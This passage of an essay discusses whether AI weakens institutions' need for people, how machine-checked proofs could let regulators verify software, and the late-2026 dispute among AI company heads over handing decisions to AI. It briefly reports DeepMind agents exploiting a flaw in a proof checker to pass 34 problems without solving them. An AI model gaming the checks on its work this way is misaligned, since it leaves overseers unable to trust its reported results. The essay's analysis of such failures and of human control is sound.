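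The hypothesis also depends on what AI will be able to do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held up well so far, but many jobs would have to disappear before governments stopped needing workers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and how many important company decisions it makes. If labour's share of income fell sharply but governments stayed just as responsive to voters, their argument would look much weaker.

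If they are right, making institutions smaller would not help much. A thousand small companies without employees would need people as little as one giant company would, and competition between them might make them automate faster. Brandeis's remedy assumed that a small business would be owned by a person who took responsibility for it.

### How AI could help outsiders check institutions

AI may also help the people who oversee institutions. A program that compared the circulated copies of the 1933 petroleum code with the signed order would have found the missing paragraph at once. With AI, a bank examiner could read every loan file instead of a sample.

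She would then have to trust the AI's reading of the files. Machine-checked proofs partly avoid this problem for software. Such a proof is a mathematical argument that a program always obeys a stated rule, written so precisely that a separate and much simpler program can verify each step.

Suppose Facebook claims that phone numbers collected for security never reach its advertising system. Engineers can test this by entering thousands of numbers and seeing where they go, but the next number might still leak. A mathematical proof would cover every number. It might run to hundreds of thousands of lines, but AI could write it. A regulator would have to read the exact rule, which might fit on a page, run a program that checks the proof, and make sure that the proof is about the same software Facebook uses. She would not have to read the proof, understand Facebook's code or trust the AI. Outsiders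 could then hold a company to a rule even if nobody understood its whole system.

The regulator has to choose the rule carefully, because the proof covers only that rule. If the rule mentions phone numbers but not predictions based on them, Facebook could still pass those predictions to advertisers. The checking software also has to be sound. DeepMind's agents had produced 37 genuine solutions when one agent found a gap in the software that checked their proofs. The agents then used the gap to pass the checks on the other 34 problems in 27 minutes without solving them.

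Proofs about an institution's software leave many important facts about the institution unchecked. A proof could show that the Defense Department's accounting program adds up its engines correctly, but not that the engines are in the warehouse. Nobody can yet define in precise mathematical terms what it means for a company to treat its customers fairly. Overseers also need a legal right to inspect an institution's records. Better software would not have given state commissions access to the books of Samuel Insull's service company.

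### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies began arguing in public about how much people should let AI decide. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote on 22 November that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over their future would be a terrible sales pitch.

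Three days after Wang's post, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would and should safely hand over some authority to superintelligent AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Anthropic disputed this and said it trained Claude to preserve human control. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how many employees held the view or exactly what they meant.

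Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was absurd to claim that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI to autocracy. Defenders of autocracy have always said that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, he wrote, but even if they were right, people should not give up self-government for efficiency. He also thought his critics were confusing AI that governs with AI that drives a car or designs a drug.

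His earlier remarks were less clear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* recalls that in February 2026 he spoke of wanting to "turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would become leaders and give orders to people. The 2024 remark was a prediction, not a recommendation, and the February remark may have been about tasks such as driving, but he did not address either one in his post. His rivals are open to a similar complaint. Without naming them, he said that some chief executives call AI "just a tool" but don't build their products any differently.

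Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sound for a single task, but it becomes harder to maintain when AI does most of the tasks that make up governing. A planning official might have an AI system that reads the applications, applies the rules, answers the objections and drafts the decisions, while she keeps the legal power to refuse any of them. If she has to sign 300 in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, which is enough to spot a wrong address but not to judge whether a neighbourhood needs another warehouse. Her town could give her more time by making fewer decisions a day, but it would then have to accept being slower than the town next door.
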